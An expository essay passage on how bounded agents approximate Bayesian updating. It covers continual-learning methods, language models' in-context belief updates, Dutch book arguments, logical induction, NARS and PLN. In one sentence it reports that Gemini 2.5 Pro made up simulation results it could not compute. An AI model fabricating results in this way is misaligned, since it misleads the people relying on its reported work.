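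*Elastic weight consolidation*, introduced in 2017, keeps two numbers for each weight: its value after the old task, θᵢ*, and an importance, Ωᵢ. While the network learns the new task, the method adds a penalty to its error,

(λ/2) × Σ Ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where λ sets the overall strength. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights have importances of 100 and 1. Moving the first by 0.1 then costs 0.5, while moving the second by the same amount costs only 0.005, so training mostly changes the second. The penalty has the same form as a normal prior on each weight, with its mean at the old value and a precision of λΩᵢ. The method therefore treats the posterior from the old task as a set of independent bell curves.

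Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, found that the importances can be badly wrong for the examples a network has learned best. The method calculates an importance from the square of the gap between the predicted probability and the right answer. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, the squared gap is 0.16. At 0.99 it is 0.0001, so an otherwise identical example contributes 1/1,600 as much protection. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) likewise points out that forgetting an example later can do harm even if the network's error on it is small now.

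A small change to the weights barely affects a confident answer, but a larger change may reverse it. A bell curve fitted where the posterior is flat can't represent the drop beyond that region. Liu and Chang reverse the sign of the network's raw scores when they calculate importance, so that confident right answers count heavily, and they report much better results than with the original method. This change seems sensible, but the new importances no longer describe the posterior's shape, so it is hard to see the result as a better approximation to Bayesian learning.

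*Variational continual learning*, from 2018, stores a mean and a variance for each weight. For every new task it looks for the distribution q that minimises

D(q ‖ q_old) − E_q[ln P(new data | θ)],

where D is relative entropy, q_old is the approximation from the previous task, and E_q is an average over q. The first term keeps q close to the old beliefs and the second rewards it for fitting the new data. This is much like assumed-density filtering, and it has the same weakness. *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* (2024) explains that the errors compound because each update relies entirely on the latest approximation, and proposes using several earlier ones as well.

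### Would a better posterior help?

Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, asked whether these crude approximations were to blame for the forgetting. On a standard test in which a network learns handwritten digits two at a time, variational continual learning with a single shared output layer barely did better than ordinary training. They then tried Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that researchers treat as the gold standard for such posteriors. (They had considered the family of methods that includes particle filters, but it couldn't cope with so many weights.)

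The experiment used a very small network, with ten hidden units, and five simple tasks in telling circles from squares. When the network learned all five together, it classified every test point correctly, so a set of weights that could handle all five tasks existed. When it learned them in sequence, with the posterior from each task serving as the prior for the next, it still forgot earlier tasks.

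The weak point was the step between tasks, where Kessler and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to the samples because samples can't serve directly as a prior. The fitted distribution left out regions of possible weights that the next task needed. The particle filter can lose a possible position of the tortoise in much the same way. The experiment therefore shows how accurate a summary has to be when nobody knows what the next task will require, but it doesn't show that exact conditionalizing would have failed.

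Kessler and colleagues also describe a case in which the calculation is exact but the result is still poor. A learner estimates a single average from observations centred on −1, which shift halfway through to centre on 1. The learner conditionalizes exactly and ends with an estimate of about 0, which is wrong for both halves. It weights every observation correctly under its model, but the model wrongly assumes that the average is constant. This supports Wang's concern about background assumptions more than his concern about limited resources.

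### Replay against summaries

Most practical systems reuse old data. In machine learning, *replay* usually means mixing some stored examples from earlier tasks with the new ones, which takes less computation than recomputing everything. Liu and Chang say that methods that store examples typically outperform those that don't, but they caution that the comparison can be misleading because privacy rules or limited memory may make storage impossible.

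*Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* compares methods unusually directly, by how close each gets to a reference posterior. The 2026 paper trains networks that take in a dataset and output a posterior, in this case for a linear regression with five predictors and 100 observations. Training on one task after another without any safeguard caused severe forgetting. Replay gave the most accurate posteriors on every task, although it stored only one subset of data from each. Elastic weight consolidation reduced forgetting but was only marginally better than a baseline that didn't use the new training method.

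A well-chosen summary of old data can still work better than stored examples. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a simple classifier that gives each input feature a weight in *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression*. Instead of storing real examples, their method builds a small set of artificial ones, chosen to reproduce how sharply the error on all the old data would rise as the weights changed. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, divided into successive tasks.

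| Method | Memory, as a share of the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored examples | 0.3% | 30% |
| Compact memory | 0.3% | 60% |
| Compact memory | 2% | 74% |
| Training on everything at once | all data | 77.6% |

For linear regression, Jung and colleagues show that such a memory can reproduce the old error exactly, which makes it another form of sufficient statistic. Its size depends on how many independent directions the features span, not on the number of examples. An exact memory also exists for their classifier, but computing it requires all the past data, so they approximate it. They say no satisfactory solution exists yet, even for networks with one or two layers.

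Replay is even more attractive for large language models, which produce text by predicting one word or part of a word at a time. *MSSR* (2026) explains that estimating importance reliably is difficult across billions of weights, whereas replay only changes the training data. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model with 560 million weights trained with replay performed similarly to a model with a billion weights trained without it. The smaller model also took less computation to run. *SuRe* (2025) got better results by favouring examples the model had predicted poorly than by choosing examples at random.

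Replayed data need not come from the original training set. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that companies that release a model's weights almost never release its training data, and finds that substitute text from the open web still limits forgetting. A model can also generate the substitute data itself. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a very small model, with two million weights, on four tasks in sequence, all with three-digit inputs: addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition. The model forgot nothing when the training on each new task included examples it had generated itself.

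This last result counts against the view that a system must keep raw data to preserve what it has learned, because the network's weights contained enough information about the old tasks to recreate them. But generated examples can only reflect the model's current state, so if the robot's thermometer was faulty in June, generated June readings would repeat the mistake. The result also covers only four arithmetic tasks, whereas the theorem of Knoblauch and colleagues about perfect memory applies to an unlimited series.

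None of these methods is fast enough for a robot that must decide in half a second, because training usually takes far longer. A deployed system would have to act on its old weights until new ones were ready, or learn without changing its weights.

### Learning in context

Language models can also learn without changing their weights. A user can put new evidence into the model's *context*, the text it takes into account when it produces an answer. The model can then go back to every earlier observation word for word, as long as the text still fits. If the model answers coherently, that shows it can work out a posterior from stored evidence, which Wang never denied was possible, but not that it can revise a summary after the evidence has gone.

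In 2024, the evidence suggested that models couldn't reliably do even the first of these. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test based on the *martingale property*. Under this property, a Bayesian's predictions shouldn't change on average when she imagines new data, because imagining data can't teach her anything. Suppose she started from the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior and has seen ten crows, nine of them black. Her probability that the next crow is black is 0.864. If she imagines that it is black, her probability that the following crow is black rises to 0.875. If she imagines that it is another colour, that probability falls to 0.792. The average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, is 0.864 again.

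Falck and colleagues gave models a series of observations, had them generate more, and checked whether their predictions drifted. With 50 yes/no outcomes in the context, most models passed when they generated 25 more but failed more often when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. They also tested GPT-4, which departed from Bayesian behaviour in several settings, including a medical example written in ordinary language. They acknowledge that small failures accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps.

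Those models are now old. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which measures how closely changes in a model's beliefs correlate with the changes Bayes' theorem requires, given the probabilities the model itself assigns to the evidence. Larger and more capable models scored higher. However, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used the same measure in games with hidden information and found that scores fell as the interaction went on, both for the beliefs the models stated and for those the researchers read from the models' internal activity.

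In the fullest recent test, *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) examined several abilities separately. They first checked whether models' probabilities for related future events were coherent. For example, a model is incoherent if it gives a film a higher probability of being rated at least 95% than of being rated at least 90%. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, they could build a Dutch book in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Asking the questions in one conversation lowered the rate to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

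The models stated much more consistent probabilities when they could see their earlier answers than they did across separate conversations. Those conversations used the same weights but shared no text, so the weights alone didn't produce one consistent set of probabilities.

Filbry and colleagues then invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, so that they knew the correct posterior after every result. They compared the models with a program that conditionalized exactly. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models soon diverged from the program, and by the end they gave the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower on average than the program did. The three models that supported reasoning came very close to the correct posterior when it was switched on, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the exact program.

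In a harder version, the posterior had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but, unable to run one, made up results. When Filbry and colleagues let it write and run code, it built a working simulation and closely approximated the posterior. This is strong evidence that the calculation is no longer an obstacle for language models on problems of this size. But in each round the model received the full description of the world and all the results so far, so it was replaying the raw data, with a fixed space and a known model. It could also take as long as it needed.

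Their other test is closer to Wang's open system. A model tries to identify an animal by asking yes/no questions, and any animal is allowed. No model can list every possibility, so it keeps a list of candidates, dropping some and adding others in each round. The paper calls this a necessary deviation from strict Bayesian updating. With reasoning, the best model stayed mostly consistent with its own probabilities for up to ten questions. But the procedure gave all the listed animals equal priors every time the list changed, which avoided the problem of how much probability a newly considered possibility should get.

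Real evidence also rarely comes with a known Bayes factor. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) showed models up to 16 pieces of scientific evidence about whether a claim was supported. By the end, Claude Opus 5's odds on the right answer had typically risen by a factor of 1.4, the smallest shift of any model, compared with 2.7 for a version of Qwen3 without reasoning. According to the paper, a larger shift isn't necessarily better, because a model may overreact to weak evidence as readily as to strong.

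Models can also infer something correctly and then fail to use it in their predictions. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) gave seven models evidence over several turns of conversation. Larger models were better at inferring the hidden quantity, and some of their updates matched the Bayesian posterior, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of what would happen next. In a single Bayesian distribution, predictions follow from the beliefs about the hidden quantity, so the two are always consistent.

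Filbry and colleagues suggest that a system for scientific work should carry an explicit record of its beliefs from one conversation to the next. The record would give the system the persistent distribution that its weights don't provide, but somebody would have to decide what to put in it, and the system would have to revise it without the original conversations.

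## Can an agent act well on beliefs that are not fully consistent?

When Filbry and colleagues questioned language models in separate conversations, they could usually build a Dutch book from the answers. NARS has the same weakness. With separate records for the two doors, it assigned an expectation of 0.5 to "the study door is shut" but 0.7 to "the study and kitchen doors are both shut".

Suppose the household robot runs NARS and trades bets at these numbers. It pays a bookmaker 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if both doors are shut, and sells him a ticket for 0.50 that pays 1 if the study door is shut. The robot is now down 0.20. If both doors are shut, it wins 1 and owes 1. If only the study door is shut, it owes 1 and wins nothing. If the study door is open, neither ticket pays. The robot therefore loses money in every case, 1.20 if only the study door is shut and 0.20 otherwise.

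### The Dutch book argument for coherence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* separates the argument into three parts. The first is an assumption that an agent with a degree of belief of 0.7 in a statement regards 0.70 as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The second is a theorem that if an agent's prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The third is the converse theorem that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse independently in 1955. Without it, an agent would have no reason to become coherent, since coherent agents might be just as exposed to guaranteed losses.

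The assumption about prices is the weak part. An agent can refuse to bet. It may never meet a clever bookmaker, and a bookmaker who took the wrong side of the bets would give it a sure gain. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1988), in *Against Conditionalization*, add that a bet ties up money until it is settled, so a sensible agent that wants a return on its money will offer less than 1 in total for a ticket on a statement and a ticket on its negation. They think an agent that guards against every possible Dutch book is paranoid, particularly if a looser policy pays better nearly all the time.

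Ramsey's own remarks suggest a better reading, in which the bookmaker only illustrates a fault in how the agent compares its options. The robot can have this fault even if it never bets. Suppose it can leave a parcel in one of two places. The first is safe from the tortoise only if both doors are shut, and the second is safe whenever the study door is shut. The robot picks the first place because it assigns a probability of 0.7 to both doors being shut and 0.5 to the study door being shut, although the second place is safe in every case where the first is.

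This shows that incoherence is a defect, but not that removing it should come before everything else. A robot carrying glasses through a doorway, for example, would drop them if it stopped to reconcile its beliefs about doors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for most agents, trying to remove all such defects would be hopeless and would do more harm than good.

### A bet against a planned change of mind

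Coherence concerns one moment, so conditionalization needs its own argument. David Lewis devised one, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

Suppose the robot gives 0.5 to E, "tonight's forecast is for rain", and 0.6 to H, "it rains tomorrow", given E. If it conditionalized on a forecast of rain, it would give H 0.6. But it plans to give H only 0.5, because its designer told it to discount forecasts. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells it three bets before the forecast:

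| Bet | Pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the forecast is for rain and it rains | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 if the forecast is not for rain | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.10 if the forecast is for rain | 0.05 |

Each price is fair by the robot's own probabilities. For example, it assigns "E and H" a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. The robot pays 0.65 in total.

If the forecast is not for rain, the second bet pays 0.60, and the robot has lost 0.05. If the forecast is for rain, the third bet pays 0.10, and the first has become a plain bet on rain tomorrow. The robot now considers 0.50 a fair price for that bet, so the bookmaker buys it back for 0.50. The robot has received 0.60 in total and again lost 0.05.

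The first two bets together amount to a bet on rain at 0.60 that is cancelled if the forecast is for anything else. The bookmaker sells this bet at 0.60 and buys it back at 0.50. The third bet spreads his profit so that he also gains when the bet on rain is cancelled. In general, his profit is the gap between the conditional probability and the planned one, multiplied by P(E). If the robot planned to move to 0.7 instead, he would reverse all the bets. Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that, conversely, an agent that conditionalizes is safe from this kind of strategy, provided the evidence meets a condition discussed below.

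### Whom does the argument bind?

The bookmaker needed to know the robot's plan before the forecast arrived. If he knew only that it wouldn't conditionalize, he couldn't tell whether to buy or sell. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* accepts that an agent that chooses its new probabilities after learning the evidence isn't exposed to a Dutch book, however it chooses them. The argument applies only to an agent that has fixed a rule in advance, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Bas van Fraassen.

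*Radical Probabilism* concludes that the argument covers only changes of belief that the agent itself can foresee. Even though a robot's program is a fixed rule, the robot may have no way to predict the program's output except by running it. A bookmaker with a copy of the program and a faster computer could predict the output and win money from the robot. This wouldn't show that the robot is irrational, because better-informed people can win money even from perfectly rational ones.

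Even then, the agent can escape by changing either its conditional probabilities or its plan. Bacchus and colleagues point out that a robot that knows it will give rain a probability of 0.5 after a forecast of rain can price the first bet at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Its conditional probability is then also 0.5, so the bookmaker has no gap to exploit. The argument therefore requires today's conditional probabilities to match the plan for tomorrow, but it doesn't establish which of the two should change.

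In 2019, Dmitri Gallow found a further condition, that the statements the agent might learn must be mutually exclusive and cover every case. If they overlap, a bookmaker can exploit an agent for conditionalizing. Suppose the tortoise is in the hall, the kitchen or the garden, with a probability of 1/3 each. The robot knows it will receive one true report, either "it isn't in the garden" or "it isn't in the hall". Both reports leave the kitchen possible, and conditionalizing on either raises the kitchen's probability to 1/2. The bookmaker buys a ticket on the kitchen from the robot at 1/3 now and sells it back at 1/2 later, so the robot loses 1/6 whatever happens.

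The robot can avoid this by conditionalizing on "the report said that it isn't in the garden", because only one of the two reports will arrive. If both reports are equally likely when the tortoise is in the kitchen, the probability that it is there stays at 1/3. This method is much like Pearl's virtual evidence. But it requires a list of every report that could arrive and how probable each would be, which an open system doesn't have. When a tortoise first crosses the doorway, the robot doesn't meet the conditions under which anyone has shown that it must conditionalize.

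### Can it be reasonable not to conditionalize?

Bacchus and colleagues go further and argue that an agent can reasonably depart from conditionalization even when the evidence is certain and the agent had considered it beforehand. They adapt Teller's example, in which two men are about to race. The men have similar records and have trained equally hard, so the agent is almost sure they will tie and gives each the same tiny chance of winning, perhaps 0.0017. It knows the second man desperately needs to win, but it has always thought motivation makes little difference. It then learns that one of them won, but not which.

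Conditionalizing gives each man a probability of 0.5 of having won. The agent instead reasons that it was too confident in a tie, that it probably gave motivation too little weight, and that the second man is therefore more likely to have won. This seems sensible. A Bayesian could include a hypothesis about the weight of motivation in the prior, and conditionalizing would then favour the second man too. But the agent hadn't worked out that prior before the race, and the surprise gave it a reason to reconsider.

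A second example is less convincing. An agent knows that Peterson is Scandinavian and probably Norwegian. It assigns probability 0.1 to "Peterson is Swedish and 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes" and 0.1 to "Peterson is Norwegian and 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes". If it learns that the 80% figure is right, conditionalizing gives 0.5 to each nationality, but Bacchus and colleagues think the agent may now favour "Swedish". Whether it should depends on why it gave the two statements equal probabilities. If it had evidence that Peterson was Norwegian, that may well balance the statistic, and 0.5 is right. If it had simply not thought about how the two statements were related, it chose its prior carelessly.

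Bacchus and colleagues acknowledge that we can describe almost any such change as conditionalizing from a corrected prior. But if an agent can choose its prior after seeing the evidence, conditionalization no longer rules out much. It is more natural to say that the agent learned something from the evidence and something else by thinking, and conditionalization describes only what it learned from the evidence.

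### Agents who don't see every consequence

The axioms require a probability of 1 for every logical truth from the start, so an agent that satisfies them can't learn anything by thinking. The statistician Leonard Savage worried that a person required to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to obey the theory in full, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

Ian Hacking's remedy, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), was to replace logical possibility with what is possible as far as the agent knows. If the robot hasn't calculated the millionth digit of π, all ten digits are possible for it, and it may give each a probability of 0.1. Its probabilities must add up to 1 over the possibilities it recognises, and they must respect the logical relations it has noticed. When it calculates the digit, it rules out nine possibilities and gives the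 tenth a probability of 1, although it has received no new evidence from the world.

The Dutch book argument supports this weaker standard quite well. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone who gives each possible digit 0.1 only by knowing the digit. Similarly, to guarantee a profit from the robot that gave 0.7 to each of the three statements about pairs of doors, the bookmaker has to know that at most two of the statements can be true. The robot meets Hacking's standard until it notices this too, and then it has to change at least one of the numbers.

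Hacking's account makes coherence achievable in practice, but also very easy, because a robot that never thinks about how its beliefs are related will notice no conflicts and so will never break the rule. The account needs a separate view of how much an agent ought to think. When the agent has half a second to decide, that depends on what it stands to lose.

### Is it better to be closer to coherence?

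A bounded agent that can't be fully coherent might still try to come close. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, the philosopher Julia Staffel argues that beliefs closer to the ideal are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. This benefit isn't obvious, since coming close to some goals is no better than missing them entirely.

In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek restates her main result that any incoherent set of probabilities can be moved towards coherence in a way that is guaranteed to make it more accurate and to reduce how much a bookmaker can take. He thinks the strategy is sound apart from a small adjustment.

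Suppose the robot gives 0.8 to "the study door is shut" and 0.6 to "the study door is open". We can measure its inaccuracy by squaring the gap between each probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding the two squares:

| Shut, open | Sure loss from buying both tickets | Inaccuracy if shut | Inaccuracy if open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.7, 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
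| 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Each step down the table helps whether the door is shut or open, and the robot benefits from the first step even if it never takes the second. But the direction in which the robot adjusts its probabilities matters. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 are also coherent, but if the door is shut, their inaccuracy is 1.28, more than three times the robot's starting inaccuracy.

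The robot can easily find a good direction when it has two statements, but with thousands of related statements it would first have to discover which of them conflict, and checking for conflicts is NP-complete. Staffel's result gives a bounded agent a good reason to repair a conflict it has found, but does not provide an efficient way to find one.

Coherence is also a poor guide to how sensible a set of beliefs is overall. Davis imagines showing people photographs of Roman Catholic priests, all of them men, and asking how probable it is that all 400,000 priests in the world are male. One coherent prior gives "all male" and "all female" a probability of 0.1 each and spreads the rest evenly over the proportions in between. After eleven photographs, the probability of "all male" rises to 0.6. Another coherent prior treats each priest as an independent coin toss. Someone with that prior who has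 seen 399,990 male priests still gives only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the last ten are all men. But if the photographs instead show babies born in Brazil last year, the second prior is much better. Davis thinks that using the wrong prior would be far more irrational than an ordinary lapse in coherence, such as giving "A and B" a higher probability than A.

*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that bounded agents often have to give up some coherence to get better results. One of its examples is a buyer choosing between three cars with automatic gearboxes:

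| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheapest car is consistent, but ends up with the car that has a one-star safety rating. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences below $1,000 and compares safety instead. She prefers car A to B and B to C on safety, but C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so she prefers C to A and her preferences are circular. The paper constructs a similar circle for judgements about which of two cities is larger, where a rule that waits for more evidence before deciding can rank city A above B, B above C, and C above A.

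The paper also points out that no quick method works everywhere, so agents do better with several, though these may give conflicting answers. The robot might use a fast rule to judge whether tiles are slippery when it has to brake, and a slow calculation when it plans its route. Forcing both to give the same answer could make the braking worse.

This doesn't refute Staffel, because she compares a set of beliefs with others nearby, whereas the paper compares ways of forming beliefs. A robot can use several methods because they are accurate and then, if it has time, fix any conflicts it notices between their answers.

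### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave the most complete account so far of how an agent could start with incoherent beliefs and improve them by thinking. They treat probabilities as prices in a market, where a ticket on a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. Each day, an algorithm publishes prices for a finite number of sentences, while a separate program proves more and more theorems.

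The traders in this market are computer programs that must work out their trades efficiently, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, counting every outcome consistent with the theorems proved so far. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

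Suppose a logical inductor prices three sentences at 0.7 each, although at most two of them can be true. A trader can sell one ticket on each, collect 2.10, and owe at most 2. If the prices never changed, the trader could make at least 0.10 every day forever, so the logical inductor must eventually correct them. But a trader that can do this for only a hundred days makes a limited profit, which doesn't count as exploitation, so the prices can be incoherent on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that each sentence's price converges and that the limiting prices form a coherent distribution.

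Each day, the algorithm takes more traders from a list of all the efficient ones and limits how much each can lose. It then combines their trades and looks for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit in any outcome. If all the traders are buying a ticket, for example, its price has to rise. Suitable prices always exist because each trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change.

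Logical inductors can handle Savage's problem. If no efficient trader can predict certain remote digits of π better than chance, the price of each possible digit approaches 0.1, and once the proving program has established a digit, the price of that digit moves towards 1. The limiting prices also give a positive probability to every sentence that the theorems don't refute. No computer can calculate a coherent distribution like this, as the earlier argument from Church and Turing showed, but a logical inductor can approach one, though it can't calculate how close it is.

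A Bayesian can be open to this kind of exploitation even if it is coherent and always conditionalizes. *Radical Probabilism* describes an agent that considers only two hypotheses about a coin that is actually fair. The probability of heads is 1/3 under the first hypothesis and 2/3 under the second, and the agent starts with equal priors. Its probability for the second hypothesis is 2/3 whenever heads is one ahead and 1/3 whenever tails is one ahead. The lead keeps changing forever, so a trader can repeatedly buy a ticket on the second hypothesis at 1/3 and sell it at 2/3. The trader never risks more than 1/3, and its profit has no limit.

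This isn't a Dutch book, because the agent is certain that one of the two hypotheses is true, and under either one the trader would eventually run out of chances. Coherence protects an agent only within the possibilities it recognises, so an open system may do better with a guarantee like the logical inductor's.

The guarantee doesn't help an agent that must act by a deadline, though. The published algorithm searches for prices by brute force. With 300 sentences and only a hundred possible prices for each, there are 10⁶⁰⁰ combinations of prices, and the algorithm also has to consider how the trades would turn out under many combinations of truth values. A faster search wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the guarantee concerns only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. The robot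 could therefore be wrong about wet tiles every evening it operates and still satisfy the definition.

### How NARS acts without a distribution

Wang doesn't require NARS to approach coherence. Each belief in NARS has a frequency, a confidence, and a list of serial numbers identifying the inputs it came from. If the robot derives a belief from inputs 41 and 57, the belief carries both numbers.

NARS compares these lists to detect shared evidence. When they overlap, it applies the *choice rule* and keeps the more confident belief, as in the example of the shared crows. The lists have a fixed maximum length to keep each step short, so a belief with a long history loses some of its numbers, and NARS may then count old evidence twice without detecting it.

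The choice rule works differently when the candidates are different answers to a question. Suppose the robot is deciding where to look for the tortoise. It has found the tortoise in the hall nine of the ten times it checked there, and in the garden the one time it checked there. The garden has the higher frequency, 1 compared with 0.9, but NARS chooses by expectation, which also depends on the amount of evidence. With k = 1, the hall's expectation is 0.864 and the garden's is 0.75, so the robot tries the hall first.

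These two expectations add up to 1.61, although the tortoise can't be in both places. A bookmaker could sell the robot a ticket on each and be sure of a profit. But the robot only needs to decide where to look first, and for that the expectations only need to be in the right order. The incoherence would matter if it had to decide how many tickets to buy, or whether a search was worth the battery power.

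NARS also has to decide what to think about. Every task, belief and concept has a *priority*, which determines how often the system selects it, and a durability, which determines how slowly the priority falls. The system repeats a short cycle:

1. It selects a concept, favouring those with a high priority.
2. It selects a task and a belief within that concept.
3. It draws whatever conclusions follow from the two together.
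4. It stores the conclusions and adjusts the priorities.

If three tasks have priorities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 and NARS selects tasks in proportion to priority, it selects them about 57%, 29% and 14% of the time. When a store is full, a new item replaces a low-priority one. Memory use therefore stays constant, and the system never has to finish a long calculation before responding.

On Friday evening, seeing wet tiles would raise the priority of the robot's beliefs about slipping. Suppose it recalls that the glasses stayed on the tray nine of the ten times it braked and two of the four times it kept going over wet tiles. The expectations are 0.864 and 0.5, so it brakes. It doesn't consult its beliefs about the weather or the study door. If a cycle takes a millisecond, it has time for 500 cycles before it must decide, and it acts on the best answer it has found by then.

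NARS isn't guaranteed to find the right beliefs in time. A highly relevant belief may have a low priority, or NARS may already have deleted it. If two beliefs conflict, the system may never consider them together. Wang accepts these failures as unavoidable when resources are insufficient, but that doesn't show that his way of allocating attention fails less often than another would. The design isn't settled either, and *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) sets out to rethink the theory of how NARS reasons about goals.

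### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Q-learning*, one of the standard methods, keeps a table of estimates of the total future reward for each action in each situation. After every action, it moves the estimate for that action a little towards the value implied by the latest result.

In 2023, Ali Beikmohammadi and Sindri Magnússon compared Q-learning with OpenNARS for Applications, a version of NARS that Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse designed for practical use. They used small games, including one in which a walker has to cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole. In the slippery version, a step goes in the intended direction a third of the time and to one side or the other the rest of the time. They concluded that neither method was always best, and that NARS was competitive,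 particularly when the results of actions were partly random.

This shows that a system without a consistent distribution can learn to act reasonably well. But the games barely test the conditions that Wang cares about. The smaller lake has 16 squares and four possible moves, so Q-learning needs a table of only 64 numbers. The squares and moves never change, the walker always knows which square it is on, and no two sources give overlapping or conflicting reports.

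Q-learning isn't a Bayesian method either, so a win over it is little evidence about probability theory. A Bayesian could represent everything the walker needs to learn about the slippery lake with fewer than 200 counts, since each of the 64 combinations of square and move leads to at most three squares. A fairer test of Wang's claim would give NARS and an approximate Bayesian system the same memory and deadlines, then introduce a faulty sensor, a duplicated report and an unfamiliar animal. It would also have to measure how much each system lost through incoherence and how much through slow or inaccurate learning.

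### Probabilistic Logic Networks

*Probabilistic Logic Networks*, a 2008 book by Ben Goertzel, Matthew Iklé, Izabela Goertzel and Ari Heljakka, describes a system (PLN) that falls between NARS and a full probability distribution. Like NARS, PLN gives each belief its own measure of evidence, draws conclusions from a few beliefs at a time, and combines independent evidence by weight. But it derives its rules from probability theory.

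The two systems differ when they chain beliefs together. Suppose the robot sees muddy prints. It believes that when it sees muddy prints, there is a 0.8 probability that somebody has come in from the garden, and that when somebody has come in from the garden, there is a 0.9 probability that the garden door is open. NARS multiplies the frequencies and gets 0.72 for the door being open, with lower confidence than either belief has.

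PLN also allows for the possibility that the prints have another cause and the door is open anyway. For this it needs to know how common the two things are in general. If somebody has recently come in from the garden 20% of the time and the door is open 30% of the time, the door is open with a probability of (0.3 − 0.2 × 0.9) / 0.8, or 0.15, when nobody has come in. The result is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75.

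This probability is correct if the prints provide no further evidence about the door once the robot knows whether somebody came in. PLN assumes this when it has no better information, but the assumption can be wrong. For example, small prints might belong to a child who never shuts doors.

The calculation also reveals some conflicts. If the robot believed that the garden door was open only 10% of the time, the probability that it was open when nobody had come in would be (0.1 − 0.18) / 0.8, or −0.1, which is impossible. PLN can reject those premises immediately because the conflict lies within a single step. NARS wouldn't detect it because its rule never uses the two general frequencies.

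PLN can express how much evidence it has with Goertzel and colleagues' *indefinite probabilities*, which build on Walley's intervals. Each one gives the probability that the estimate will lie in a certain range after a certain number of further observations. With the 14 crows, 12 of them black, and a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, there is a probability of about 0.95 that the estimate will lie between 0.74 and 0.90 after ten more crows. A robot that had seen 1,400 crows in the same proportion would have a much narrower range.

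PLN doesn't check that all its beliefs fit one distribution. If one chain of reasoning gives the open door a probability of 0.75 and another gives it 0.4, the system takes a weighted average without revising the beliefs that led to either number. Those beliefs and the average may not fit any single distribution. PLN is therefore exposed to Dutch books in the same way as NARS, though it should produce fewer conflicts when its independence assumptions are roughly right, because each step follows probability theory. But it needs general frequencies that NARS can do without, and the robot would have to guess them for something as new as the tortoise.
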